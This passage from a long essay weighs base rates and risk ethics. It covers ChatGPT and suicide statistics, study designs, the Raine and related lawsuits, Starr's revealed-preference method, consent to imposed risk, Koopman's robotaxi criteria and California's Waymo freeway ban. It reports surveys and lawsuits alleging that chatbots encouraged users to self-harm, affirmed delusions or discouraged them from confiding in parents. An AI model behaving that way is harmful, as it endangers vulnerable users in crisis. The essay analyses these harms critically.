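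OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already made a similar estimate in an interview with Tucker Carlson (transcript dated September 10, 2025; The Singju Post, 2025). He started with 15,000 suicides a week worldwide, supposed that 10% of those people used ChatGPT, and arrived at 1,500 (Fortune, 2025). The annual figure of 720,000 is about 13,800 a week, and 10% of that is 1,380. The two estimates are close because 800 million is about a tenth of the world's population, which makes them the same calculation with different rounding.

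However, the arithmetic doesn't support Altman's suggestion that these 1,500 people may have talked to ChatGPT and then died anyway. "We probably didn’t save their lives," he said. The 10% covers everyone who used ChatGPT, including people who only asked it for recipes. The calculation also assumes that ChatGPT has no effect on suicide, so it can't show whether ChatGPT failed to save these people, made things worse for some of them, or saved others who would otherwise have died.

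### What the baseline refutes and what it hides

If nearly 1,400 weekly users would die by suicide every week even without ChatGPT, then many people will have used it within days of their deaths. Recent use is therefore very weak evidence that the chatbot contributed. A newspaper could report a new case every day for a year without showing that ChatGPT had raised the suicide rate among its users.

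But the same large baseline can hide real harm. If the product raised users' suicide rate by 1%, the expected 72,000 deaths a year would increase by 720, or about two a day. A 1% fall would save as many lives. Either change would alter the average user's risk by only 0.9 micromorts a year, and it would not be detectable in the total because the baseline is too uncertain. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* reports that about 49,000 Americans died by suicide in 2023, which is between 14 and 15 per 100,000. If ChatGPT's users had the American rate instead of the world rate, the expected number of deaths would be about 117,000. The difference between the two baselines is more than 60 times the effect of a 1% rise.

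An average can also hide how the risk is distributed. Suppose all 720 extra deaths occurred among the 1.2 million people showing explicit signs of planning, and the same people made up this group all year. Their added risk would be 600 micromorts each, and everyone else's would be zero.

Excess deaths are also a net figure. A chatbot that talked 2,000 people out of suicide and contributed decisively to the deaths of 2,000 others would cause no excess deaths. The net figure would matter to someone deciding whether to take the product off the market, but it would not reduce the product's role in the second group's deaths.

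### What it would take to detect an effect

The cleanest test would randomly assign some people to use a chatbot and others to go without. If each group has *N* people followed for a year, the annual suicide rate without the chatbot is *r*, and the chatbot changes that rate by a proportion *d*, then the expected difference in deaths is *dNr*, with a standard deviation of about √((2 + *d*)*Nr*). For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the conventional 5% level, the expected difference must be about 2.8 standard deviations, which requires about 7.84(2 + *d*)/*d*² deaths in the group without the chatbot.

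| Effect of the chatbot on the suicide rate | Deaths needed in the comparison group | People needed in each group for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles it | 24 | 260,000 |
| Raises it by 10% | 1,650 | 18 million |
| Raises it by 1% | 158,000 | 1.75 billion |

A trial would need almost as many people to detect a fall of 1% as to detect a rise of 1%. Neither trial is possible, because the two groups together would contain more than a third of humanity.

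A trial could be smaller if it recruited only people at high risk. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, quotes Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four in every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. If the rate is 3.5%, detecting a 10% change in that rate would take about 47,000 people in each group, followed for two years. The trial would still be huge, and it would be hard to justify giving half of the participants a product that might be dangerous.

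Researchers can study far more people by linking records of chatbot use to health and death records, but the result then depends on the comparison group, as it does with robotaxis. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, a 2026 study of a mental health chatbot, cites data showing that nearly half of users with mental health conditions turn to such tools for psychological support. A long-term study described in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 review, found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI. Heavy users could therefore have a higher suicide rate than other people even if chatbots did them no harm. Comparing each person's use just before death with the same person's use some months earlier would control for stable differences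 between people, but worsening depression could still cause both the heavier use and the death.

Researchers can also look for a change in a whole country's deaths after a known date. *Suicide prevention plans and suicide mortality in Spain, 2010-2023* (Flórez, Espandian and colleagues, 2025) used this design, called an interrupted time series. It would work for chatbots only if the effect were large. If a third of Americans used a chatbot that raised their risk by 1%, annual suicides would increase by about 160. Chance alone typically changes an annual total of 49,000 by about 220, and changes in the economy or in access to treatment can add to that. A 10% effect would add about 1,600 deaths, which would stand out from chance but could still have other explanations.

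The most practical experiment is probably one that only a chatbot company could run. The company could give a new safeguard to a random half of its users first and, with suitable privacy protections, compare deaths in the two halves. This would show which version of the chatbot was safer, but not whether people would be better off with no chatbot. Even this experiment could miss a 1% effect, so a finding of "no significant difference" would not rule out a difference of hundreds of deaths a year.

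### What recent studies measured

Much of the research from 2025 and 2026 measures what chatbots say to people in distress, or how those people feel afterwards, rather than how many die. The most worrying figures come from a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, described in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*. In the survey, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger adolescents reported both more often than older ones.

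If those answers are even roughly right, the problem is common. The answers are hard to compare with OpenAI's 0.15%, which covers one product, users of all ages and a single week, and counts what users said to the chatbot rather than what it said to them. The survey also relied on the adolescents' own judgement of what counted as encouragement. Because it was taken at one time, it can't show whether encouragement made those who reported it more suicidal, or whether adolescents who were already suicidal had more of these conversations.

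Collections of cases give more detail but don't include the total number of users, so they can't show how common harm is. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* analysed 185 accounts from people who believed that a chatbot had damaged their own or someone else's mental health. These people chose to come forward, and the study does not claim to estimate how common such harm is or to show whether chatbots caused it. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a 2026 review of news coverage, found at least three suicides or suicide attempts in which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed. Journalists write about unusual cases, so they are unlikely to report on someone whom a chatbot persuaded to call a friend. Such collections help researchers identify ways a chatbot might do harm, such as agreeing with someone's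 delusions, and decide what to test.

There is also some evidence of benefit. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* cites a few studies suggesting that AI tools designed for mental health can improve symptoms and well-being. Randomized trials of such tools avoid bias from who chooses to use them, but they are far too small to detect an effect on suicide. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessment alone, and measured depression, anxiety and well-being. At the world suicide rate, a group that size would have about one suicide every 60 years. Better mood might well lower the risk of suicide, but a product that helps most users a little can still severely harm a few.

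OpenAI's own tests measure the quality of the chatbot's answers. Clinicians who reviewed difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the version of GPT-5 released in October 2025 than from GPT-4o, an older model. In a separate automated test of more than 1,000 hard cases, 91% of the new version's answers were rated as meeting OpenAI's standards, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. These look like real improvements. But the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time about which answers were desirable, and nobody knows how many deaths a given reduction in bad answers prevents.

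The safest response is also unclear. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that a chatbot that cuts off a conversation may abandon someone in a crisis. They also report a suggestion that chatbots could act like the "gatekeepers" in some suicide prevention programmes, who are members of the public trained to ask directly about suicidal thoughts and guide people to help. A chatbot that did this well might save lives, particularly among people who would never ring a crisis line. The studies described here are consistent with net harm or net benefit, and with large effects on some people that cancel out in the total.

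### The lawsuits

The best-known lawsuit is *Raine v. OpenAI*. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide, filed it in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which holds a company responsible for a defective product even if it took care. According to the article, the parents also criticize OpenAI for deciding not to block conversations about self-harm with the technology it had for blocking requests for copyrighted material.

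OpenAI replied in November 2025 that a full reading of the chats showed the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it.

Other families soon sued. Fortune (2025) reported seven suits in November 2025 over suicides and delusions, some involving people said to have had no earlier mental health problems. In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve cases, including Raine, into a coordinated proceeding, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes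 the motion that led to the order. The motion described eight of the cases, including five wrongful-death claims over people aged 16 to 48.

The number of suits has grown quickly. At a hearing in July, lawyers for the families said the total could rise from about two dozen to 50 or more, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last years. In mid-October the California proceeding was still taking in new cases. A separate federal case over a chatbot's alleged role in two deaths is also going ahead, after the judge refused in April to pause it while the state cases continued (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

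State governments have also sued, but on different grounds. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. A state could in principle prove that a company misled the public without proving that its product caused any particular death.

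The number of lawsuits is not a reliable estimate of the number of deaths chatbots have caused. Some suits may fail, and other families may never look at a relative's chats or may not want to sue. Comparing 50 suits with 72,000 expected deaths therefore does not show that chatbots cause almost no deaths.

### One death and a death rate

A court hearing a negligence claim has to decide whether the company failed to take reasonable care and whether that failure caused this person's death. The 72,000 expected deaths are irrelevant to whether the company took reasonable care. A hospital may have fewer deaths than average and still be liable for the death of a patient whose surgeon operated drunk. Similarly, a company that knew its chatbot sometimes encouraged suicidal users, and could easily have prevented it, can't defend itself by showing that most users who died would have died anyway. OpenAI's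 figure of 0.15% may help families in later cases, as evidence that the company knew how many vulnerable people were using its product.

The base rate is relevant to causation, but it is a poor guide to a single case. Suppose ChatGPT raised users' suicide rate by 1% and prevented no deaths. There would be 72,720 suicides among users each year, 720 of which would not have happened without it. If a court knew only that the person who died had used ChatGPT, the probability that the product caused the death would be (*R* − 1)/*R*, where *R* is the suicide rate with the product divided by the rate without it. Here that is 0.01/1.01, or about 1%. Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so all 72,720 families would lose, including the 720 with a valid claim. American courts have sometimes asked people suing over drugs or chemicals for evidence that the product at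 least doubled the risk, because the probability reaches 50% when *R* = 2.

Families suing over chatbots usually have much more evidence, because the conversations were saved. If the record shows that a chatbot talked someone out of telling a parent how they felt, that is evidence about that person's death, and the average effect on 800 million users does little to weaken it.

Both sides also argue from the person's history, and each argument has limits. OpenAI's account of Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts makes it more plausible that he would have died without ChatGPT. But Litman estimates that at least 96 of every 100 people at high risk do not die by suicide within a couple of years, so such a history doesn't make a death inevitable. Raine's history may also have made him more susceptible to a bad answer. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group representing the family of a 15-year-old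 in a case filed in October 2026, says that he had no history of mental health problems and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. That strengthens the case against the chatbot, but less than it may seem to, because people whom clinicians judge to be at low risk sometimes act on suicidal thoughts they have never expressed, as Saltz and Leibowicz note.

Clinicians also deal with one person at a time, but they have to act before anyone knows the outcome. Saltz and Leibowicz describe how clinicians combine what a patient says with circumstances such as isolation or a recent crisis, and with past behaviour, which is the strongest predictor. Even then, nobody can predict with certainty who will die. A clinician who waited until death was more likely than not would almost never help anyone, since even people at high risk have only a few per cent chance of dying by suicide.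 For the same reason, a chatbot should reply carefully to someone who mentions a suicide plan, even though that person will probably survive.

A regulator, by contrast, has to consider the suicide rate among users, because a rule affects everyone who uses the product. A requirement to end every conversation about suicide might prevent some deaths and cause others by leaving people with nobody to talk to. The chats of one person who died can reveal a dangerous fault, but the regulator needs data on all users, including those who got help and lived, to learn which of these effects would be larger. It can still order a company to fix a fault with an obvious remedy, such as a chatbot that encourages a child to self-harm, without waiting years to learn whether the suicide rate has changed.

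## Voluntary and imposed risk

In crash and suicide rates, every death counts the same, whether or not the person who died had chosen to run the risk. Most people think the choice matters. A climber who falls has less to complain of than a pedestrian hit by a car on the pavement, even if both faced the same number of micromorts. Anyone who compares robotaxi deaths with total road deaths therefore has to decide how much weight to give that difference. One early answer was to infer the weight from the death rates themselves.

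### Starr's thousandfold ratio

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate from accident statistics how much risk the public accepts. He argued that societies reach an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its social harms through trial, error and correction. If he was right, researchers can infer what risks people accept from the death rates of long-established activities, without asking them. Economists call this the method of revealed preferences.

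For each activity, Starr estimated the deaths per person-hour of exposure and the yearly benefit per person in dollars. He measured the benefit of voluntary activities, such as skiing, by how much participants spent on them, and the benefit of involuntary ones, such as living with electric power, by how much they added to people's incomes. He then plotted risk against benefit and drew one line for voluntary activities and another for involuntary ones.

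The two lines lay about a factor of a thousand apart, which Starr took to mean that the public will accept roughly a thousand times more risk from a voluntary activity than from an involuntary one with the same benefit. Along each line, risk seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much to people could be eight times as dangerous. Accident rates and wages in mining appeared to follow the same rule.

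Starr's third finding concerned background mortality. As more Americans travelled by car and aeroplane, the risk per hour of travel fell, and for cars it levelled off near the death rate from disease. He suggested that people use that rate as a psychological yardstick for other risks. He also calculated that the Vietnam War, spread over American society, carried a risk not very different from that of disease. The American death rate of 9,000 per million a year, given earlier, comes to about one micromort an hour, and most of those deaths are from disease. For a hazard that people live beside day and night, a thousandth of that rate would be about 9 micromorts a year.

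Starr qualified these results, but other writers soon quoted them as laws of behaviour. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalysed his data to test whether they supported the equations. They first subtracted two dollars an hour from miners' wages, about what coal miners earned for basic services in 1967, because part of any wage pays for the work itself. They treated the remainder as payment for danger. The cubic relationship then disappeared, and risk rose roughly linearly with pay. Small coal mines also tended to pay less than large ones despite having more accidents, the opposite of what we would expect if wages compensated miners for risk.

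The lines for society at large don't support a fixed ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk either. When Otway and Cohen fitted curves to Starr's own points, risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones. The gap between them therefore shrinks about eighteenfold with each doubling of the benefit. A thousandfold gap closes, and the lines cross, after roughly a fivefold rise in benefit.

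Otway and Cohen put little trust in their own curves, because the involuntary line had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had given natural hazards no benefit and placed them on the chart arbitrarily. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much national income would vanish without it, while Otway and Cohen got about $100 from the industry's sales. Neither figure is clearly right. But if acceptable risk rises with the cube of benefit, a tenfold error in the benefit changes it by a factor of a thousand. Using the lower figure would move electric power onto the voluntary line.

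Otway and Cohen thought personal control and the chance to avoid a risk probably affect whether people accept it. They called any particular number "speculative". The thousandfold ratio should not be used to convert robotaxi deaths into skiing deaths.

### Asking people instead

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tried the more direct method in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). They asked 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, to judge 30 activities and technologies ranging from swimming and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Some participants judged the risk of dying and others the benefit to society. They ranked the 30, gave the lowest a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion. Everyone then said whether each activity's present risk was acceptable, could be higher or was too high, and if it was too high, how many times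 safer the activity would have to be. Finally they rated each activity on nine seven-point scales, one of which ran from voluntary to involuntary.

*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeats the study and reports the original figures beside its own. In 1978 voluntariness had almost no correlation with how risky an activity seemed (*r* = 0.08). That doesn't refute Starr, who was describing how much risk people accept, not how much they perceive. He got some support on acceptance, because participants called higher levels of risk acceptable for more beneficial activities, though the correlation was modest (0.42 among those who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits).

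Voluntariness, however, was not the only influence. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that in surveys of this kind, familiarity, control, fairness, knowledge and the potential for catastrophe also affected the risk people would accept for a given benefit. These qualities tend to occur together. People who rate a hazard as voluntary usually also rate it as controllable and well understood, so Starr may have attributed effects to voluntariness that were partly due to control or familiarity.

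The repeat study, run online in 2013 with 75 American adults, found a larger role for choice. With the other eight ratings held constant, each step towards "involuntary" was associated with about 10 more points of perceived risk, on a scale where average scores ranged from 17 to 77. I would not rely on that estimate, because voluntariness and controllability were so closely correlated (0.80) that 30 activities are too few to separate their effects. The same model also implied that people find controllable activities riskier, other things being equal. The link between benefit and acceptable risk had also disappeared.

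The ratings also cast doubt on Starr's sorting of activities. Commercial aviation and motor vehicles were two of the four points on his line for involuntary activities, but the 2013 participants rated them 2.9 and 3.0 on the seven-point scale, on the voluntary side of the midpoint of 4.

### Why tolerance is not consent

Starr's method treats a death rate that has lasted as one that people have agreed to. In the 1978 survey, half of the judgements were that an activity should be safer, and only 40% were that its risk was acceptable. By 2013 the share wanting more safety had fallen to about a quarter, but cars were an exception. Participants who had rated risks said that motor vehicles would need to be nearly eight times safer, and those who had rated benefits said nearly five times. Most Americans travel by car anyway, but driving to work because there is no bus does not show that someone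 accepts the road death rate.

Survey answers have their own weakness. Participants were told to call a risk acceptable once further safety was not worth its price, but they could ask for safer cars without naming that price or paying it. Behavior and survey answers are both imperfect evidence of the risks people would agree to.

Otway and Cohen point out that accident statistics record how dangerous an activity was, not how dangerous people believed it to be when they took it up. Better surveys would not solve this problem. Smokers who had never heard of a link with lung cancer did not meaningfully accept that risk. The statistics also don't show who could refuse a risk. A town may put up with a polluting plant because its residents can't afford to move. If a death rate became acceptable merely by lasting, no long-standing death rate could be too high, and the reforms that made cars and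 factories safer would have been mistakes.

People often compare the harm from robotaxis with the forty thousand deaths on American roads each year. The country has put up with that many deaths, but the figure doesn't show that the people who died, or anyone else, agreed to the risk.

### When may one person put another at risk?

*Imposed Risk Controversies*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts a risk as imposed only if other people are responsible for the source of the harm. That excludes fires that the victim started and natural events such as tidal waves. It also excludes defective products, since the buyer agreed to the purchase. Under this definition, robotaxis impose a risk on pedestrians but not on their passengers.

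Nearly everything people do imposes some risk on others. Driving to a shop might kill a cyclist, and lighting a gas stove might burn down the flat next door. A rule against all imposed risk would forbid most everyday activities, so the useful question is which risks people may impose, and on what terms.

Robert Nozick approached the question through rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). On his view people have rights that others may not violate even to produce a better total outcome, and killing a pedestrian violates one of them. It is much less clear whether imposing a one-in-a-million chance of death does. If it does, nobody may drive. If only larger risks count, there has to be a threshold, and Nozick could see no principled way for the natural-rights tradition to set one. He turned to compensation, which works tolerably for dented cars but not for deaths, because nobody can compensate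 the person who died. A threshold would also fail to limit total risk, since a thousand companies could each add one micromort a year to a person's life without crossing it, and together add a one-in-a-thousand chance of death each year.

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that whether an act is permissible depends on whether anyone could reasonably reject the principles that would permit it. Scanlon compares people's objections one at a time, so small gains to millions cannot be added together to outweigh one person's death. For the same reason, he thinks a television station should interrupt a football match to rescue a technician who is getting painful shocks from its equipment.

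The strength of an objection to a risk depends on whether it is measured before or after the outcome is known. Beforehand, each person faces about 118 micromorts a year from traffic and gains a great deal of mobility, so nobody has a strong objection. By the end of the year, some forty thousand people have died, and no single commuter's convenience compares with a death. Measuring objections afterwards would therefore seem to rule out driving, while measuring them beforehand would seem to permit almost anything that picks its victims by lottery, including schemes that are certain to kill someone. Scanlon's book argues against discounting an objection just because the harm was unlikely. It holds that people owe one another reasonable precautions, and that a principle demanding more would confine everybody's life too much. That sounds right, but it is hard to say why one person's confinement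 should outweigh another's death unless the confinement of many people is being added together after all.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson presumes that people have a right not to be put at risk, but argues that others may override it when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but they all get to drive. Accident law contains a similar idea. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, Fletcher (1972) contrasts tests of liability based on social utility with one based on reciprocity, meaning the degree of risk that the two parties impose on each other.

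Fair exchange explains more of ordinary morality than a threshold does, and it applies to small risks as well as large ones, but it is vague. Someone who never drives still eats food that arrives by lorry, so whether traffic benefits them depends on how much of the economy counts as part of the system. It also depends on the alternative, since the same system can leave a pedestrian better off than they would be without cars but much worse off than they would be with lower speed limits.

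### The case for counting lives

A defender of robotaxis may reply that if the cars reduce deaths, every objection about consent amounts to preferring more deaths, as long as they happen in the familiar way.

This reply has considerable merit. The people human drivers kill did not consent either. A pedestrian has no more say over a stranger's drinking than over Waymo's software, so the status quo is no more voluntary. Someone who did not know whether they would be a rider, a pedestrian or a driver would also choose the arrangement with the fewest deaths, because it gives them the best chance of survival. Refusing a safer technology also harms people, though nobody can identify them.

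A lower death toll improves everyone's chances only if everyone faces the same risk. In *Risk*, a guide written for a National Research Council committee, Fischhoff notes that cost-benefit analysts seldom remind readers that their totals ignore who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. On the roads, the people who bear the costs are often not the ones who benefit.

Of the people a driverless car puts at risk, its riders have the least reason to object, because they choose the trip, benefit from it and could take an ordinary taxi instead. But their consent depends on what they know, so it does not cover faults that the company knows about and does not disclose.

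Other drivers exchange risks with robotaxis too, but the exchange is different. A human driver who runs a red light may die in the crash, so both sides have a reason to be careful. An empty robotaxi has no one inside who could die, and its owner risks money, its reputation and its permit. Those incentives may be powerful for a company, perhaps stronger than fear is for a drunk driver, but regulators have to keep them strong.

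Pedestrians have the best case for special protection from robotaxis. They pose very little danger to the cars, may never ride in one, and can't avoid the streets. Giving each pedestrian a veto wouldn't work, because a single refusal would also stop human drivers. But pedestrians can reasonably ask that robotaxis leave them no worse off than human-driven cars did. Checking this requires separate crash rates for pedestrians, with and without robotaxis, because a fleet's average rate combines people inside cars with people outside them.

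### Koopman's crosswalk

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the safety specialist Philip Koopman tests comparisons of total deaths with an extreme hypothetical, which he stresses he does not expect to happen. Every car in the United States becomes autonomous overnight, and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children in marked crosswalks in school zones, hit by cars that were speeding and had just run a red light. Koopman guesses that the public would focus far more on the dead children than on the 30,000 lives saved, and thinks it would have good reason to.

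The reason goes beyond headlines. With roughly 50 million schoolchildren in the country, each would face about 200 micromorts a year from school crossings alone. That is well above the 118 that the average American now faces from all traffic, while the risk to every adult would fall to zero. The children would have grounds to object even before anyone knew which of them would die, because they would bear all the risk of a system that mainly made other people safer.

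Koopman calls a pattern of incidents with a common feature a risk hot spot, and considers it especially serious when it concentrates risk on a vulnerable group. In the related case of risk transfer, one group becomes safer while another becomes less safe. He imagines robotaxis that never kill their affluent riders but triple the danger to pedestrians. Pedestrian deaths would rise from the 2022 figure of 7,522 to about 22,600, but total deaths would fall by more than 17,000.

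His remedy is to stop looking for one number. He borrows the idea of "satisficing" from the social scientist Herbert Simon, in which a design must meet a minimum standard on each of several requirements and cannot make up for failing one by excelling at another. His suggested requirements for autonomous vehicles are:

- a positive risk balance, meaning no more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles cause;
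- defensive driving as good as a competent commercial driver's;
- no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users;
- no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall;
- obedience to the rules of the road, with justified exceptions;
- no behaviour that could cost a human driver their licence;
- conformity with the industry's safety and security standards;
- no increase in deaths per head of population through extra driving or the decline of public transport.

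A fleet can meet some of these requirements and fail others. The crosswalk fleet meets the first but fails several others. Koopman also imagines a fleet in which every car drives like an average 18-year-old. It might have no single defect that a regulator could order the company to fix, but it would fail the requirement on average safety because it would make the roads more dangerous than today's mixture of drivers does.

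The requirement about groups needs more work than the others. Almost any change on the roads makes somebody worse off, so an analyst who divides the public finely enough will find a group that has lost. Some groups would appear to have lost by chance alone. If a fleet had no effect on any of 20 groups and a regulator ran an independent test on each at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 64%. Regulators would have to choose the groups in advance and have reasons for the choice, such as a group's inability to protect itself.

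### What refusing would cost

Someone who counts lives can reply to Koopman that rejecting the crosswalk fleet leaves 40,000 people dead each year instead of 10,000. On this view, the extra 30,000 deaths matter as much as the deaths of the children the fleet would have killed, and some of the 30,000 are children too. Even a delay would lead to more deaths. If engineers needed six months to fix the red-light fault, launching at once would mean about 5,000 deaths in that time, compared with 20,000 under human drivers.

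The answer works only if the choice is between the whole fleet and none of it. A city could let the cars run everywhere except in school zones, or cap their speed there. If human drivers took over in those zones, the resulting deaths would almost certainly number fewer than 7,522, the toll for pedestrians of all ages on all American roads. This arrangement would save more lives than the full launch and also spare the children. In most real cases the fault can be separated from the benefit in a similar way, and a company that cites the total to avoid such a restriction is deflecting.

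Suppose, though, that the only options are 40,000 deaths a year spread across the population or 10,000 a year among children. Under Koopman's rule, the second option is unacceptable, because a design must meet every requirement, however well it does on the others. That is very hard to defend when it means 30,000 more deaths a year. He writes in a note that acceptance will start with designs that save somewhat fewer lives but meet the other requirements, and that less stark outcomes differ from his example in degree. But once degree matters, the ban on risk transfer works more like a strong consideration than a fixed limit, and somebody has to say how much it should count against lives saved.

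Koopman also moves between what the public will accept and what it ought to accept. Companies would have to plan for an outcry over the crosswalk deaths, but the outcry would not by itself make the objection sound, just as decades of quiet about road deaths did not make those deaths acceptable. His argument depends on the risk being unfairly distributed, which would be true even if the deaths got no press coverage.

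### California's freeway ban

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Fortune reported that month, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, that several cars had driven into a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo says its cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt. It then suspended driverless freeway trips nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued its service on city streets.

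The state would have found no reason to act in a count of deaths, and Waymo's overall record of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have weighed against acting. But that comparison leaves out freeways, so it is little evidence of how the cars behave there and no evidence of whether they can recognise a closed lane. Koopman lists entering closed construction areas as an example of a risk hot spot, and construction workers among the people such patterns may endanger. Road crews work on foot beside fast traffic and depend on drivers to respect the barriers, yet they get no particular benefit from a robotaxi's trip.

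The ban could still lead to deaths. Some passengers will have switched to human drivers on the same freeways, and others will have taken longer routes through city streets. The number of extra deaths is probably small, because the company's entire driverless mileage up to June 2026 would have led to only about three deaths at the national rate. The stakes were far lower than in Koopman's imaginary case, where refusing the fleet would mean 30,000 more deaths a year.

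The state also limited its order to the kind of road where the fault had appeared. The most relevant evidence for lifting the order would be a demonstration that the cars now recognise road closures and stop for officers, which another hundred million safe miles on city streets would not provide.

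## Dread and novelty: error or reason

Whether people chose a hazard affects how they react to it, but they also tend to fear it more if it is new or could kill many people at once, even when it kills very few in an ordinary year. Most background deaths come from familiar causes that kill people one or two at a time, so a comparison with them leaves out both qualities. Some researchers treat the extra fear as a mistake that leads to more deaths, and others think it reflects things that a count of deaths doesn't measure.

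### How the psychometric method works

The 1978 survey by Fischhoff and colleagues was an early example of the psychometric method, in which people rate many hazards on many scales and researchers look for patterns in the average ratings. The scales included how new a hazard is, how well scientists understand it, and whether people can think about it calmly. Rating 30 hazards on nine scales produced 270 averages, which are hard to interpret directly.

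Many of the scales turn out to carry similar information. Hazards that people rate as likely to be fatal, for example, usually also get high ratings for dread. Factor analysis uses these correlations to replace the scales with a few underlying dimensions, or factors. With two factors, it approximates each rating as

*z*ᵢₖ ≈ *a*ₖ*D*ᵢ + *b*ₖ*U*ᵢ

Here *z*ᵢₖ is hazard *i*'s average rating on scale *k*, in standard deviations above or below the mean for all hazards. *D*ᵢ and *U*ᵢ are the hazard's scores on the two factors, and *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ show how closely the scale is related to each factor. Researchers choose the values that minimize the overall error. Many pairs of factors fit equally well, so they pick a pair that makes each scale depend mostly on one factor, and name each factor after the scales most closely related to it.

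Paul Slovic's 1987 article *Perception of Risk*, in the journal Science, reports how people rated 81 hazards on 18 scales. The most important factor was dread, which combines ratings of a hazard as catastrophic, fatal and frightening. In this analysis it also included lack of control and an unfair division of risks and benefits. The "unknown" factor combined ratings of a hazard as new, unobservable, poorly understood and slow to show its harm. Nuclear power scored high on both factors. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier people thought it was and the more they wanted strict government regulation.

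Other data can produce different factors. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) used nine scales to study Americans' views of four subjects: Covid, mpox and the vaccines against each. For all four, ratings of catastrophe, dread and fatality went together, as did ratings of how little the public and scientists knew. For two of them, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor. Because the study analysed the four separately, its factors describe differences between people, while Slovic's describe differences between hazards. Someone can find Covid terrifying and still think it easy to avoid, even if frightening hazards are usually hard to avoid. This is a reason to keep objections about dread separate from objections about consent, since a company can persuade people that its product isn't frightening without showing that they agreed to the risk.

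### Why experts ranked nuclear power twentieth

*Rating the Risks*, an earlier study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, compared how 15 professional risk assessors and three other groups (students, members of the League of Women Voters and members of a business club) ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. The students and the League members put nuclear power first, and the club members put it eighth. In the rankings that Slovic reprinted in 1987, the experts put it twentieth and motor vehicles first. They also ranked X-rays and swimming as riskier than the other groups did.

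The researchers found estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' risk ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with these estimates, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups. None of the nine scales helped explain the experts' ratings, but the students' and League members' ratings were almost perfectly predictable from dread, lethality and their own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. The experts seem to have taken "risk" to mean deaths per year, and the lay participants to have meant something broader. So an engineer who calls a reactor low-risk and a neighbour who calls it high-risk may agree about how many people it kills in a typical year.

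The students and League members gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year. Their estimates for a disastrous year explain much or all of the gap between their fear and the death statistics. Almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths in such a year, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a US government assessment from 1975, put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later cancers. It estimated the chance of such an accident in a given year, with 100 reactors operating, at about one in two million.

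The lay estimates may well have been far too high, but a safe record could not show that. A disaster that killed 100,000 people once every 10,000 years would average ten deaths a year, and a century of records would have a 99% chance of containing no such disaster. The government's odds therefore had to come from engineering models. In 1978 an official review led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the Reactor Safety Study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures. The experts' confidence was therefore also open to question, although this doesn't make 100,000 deaths likely.

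### What a small accident can signal

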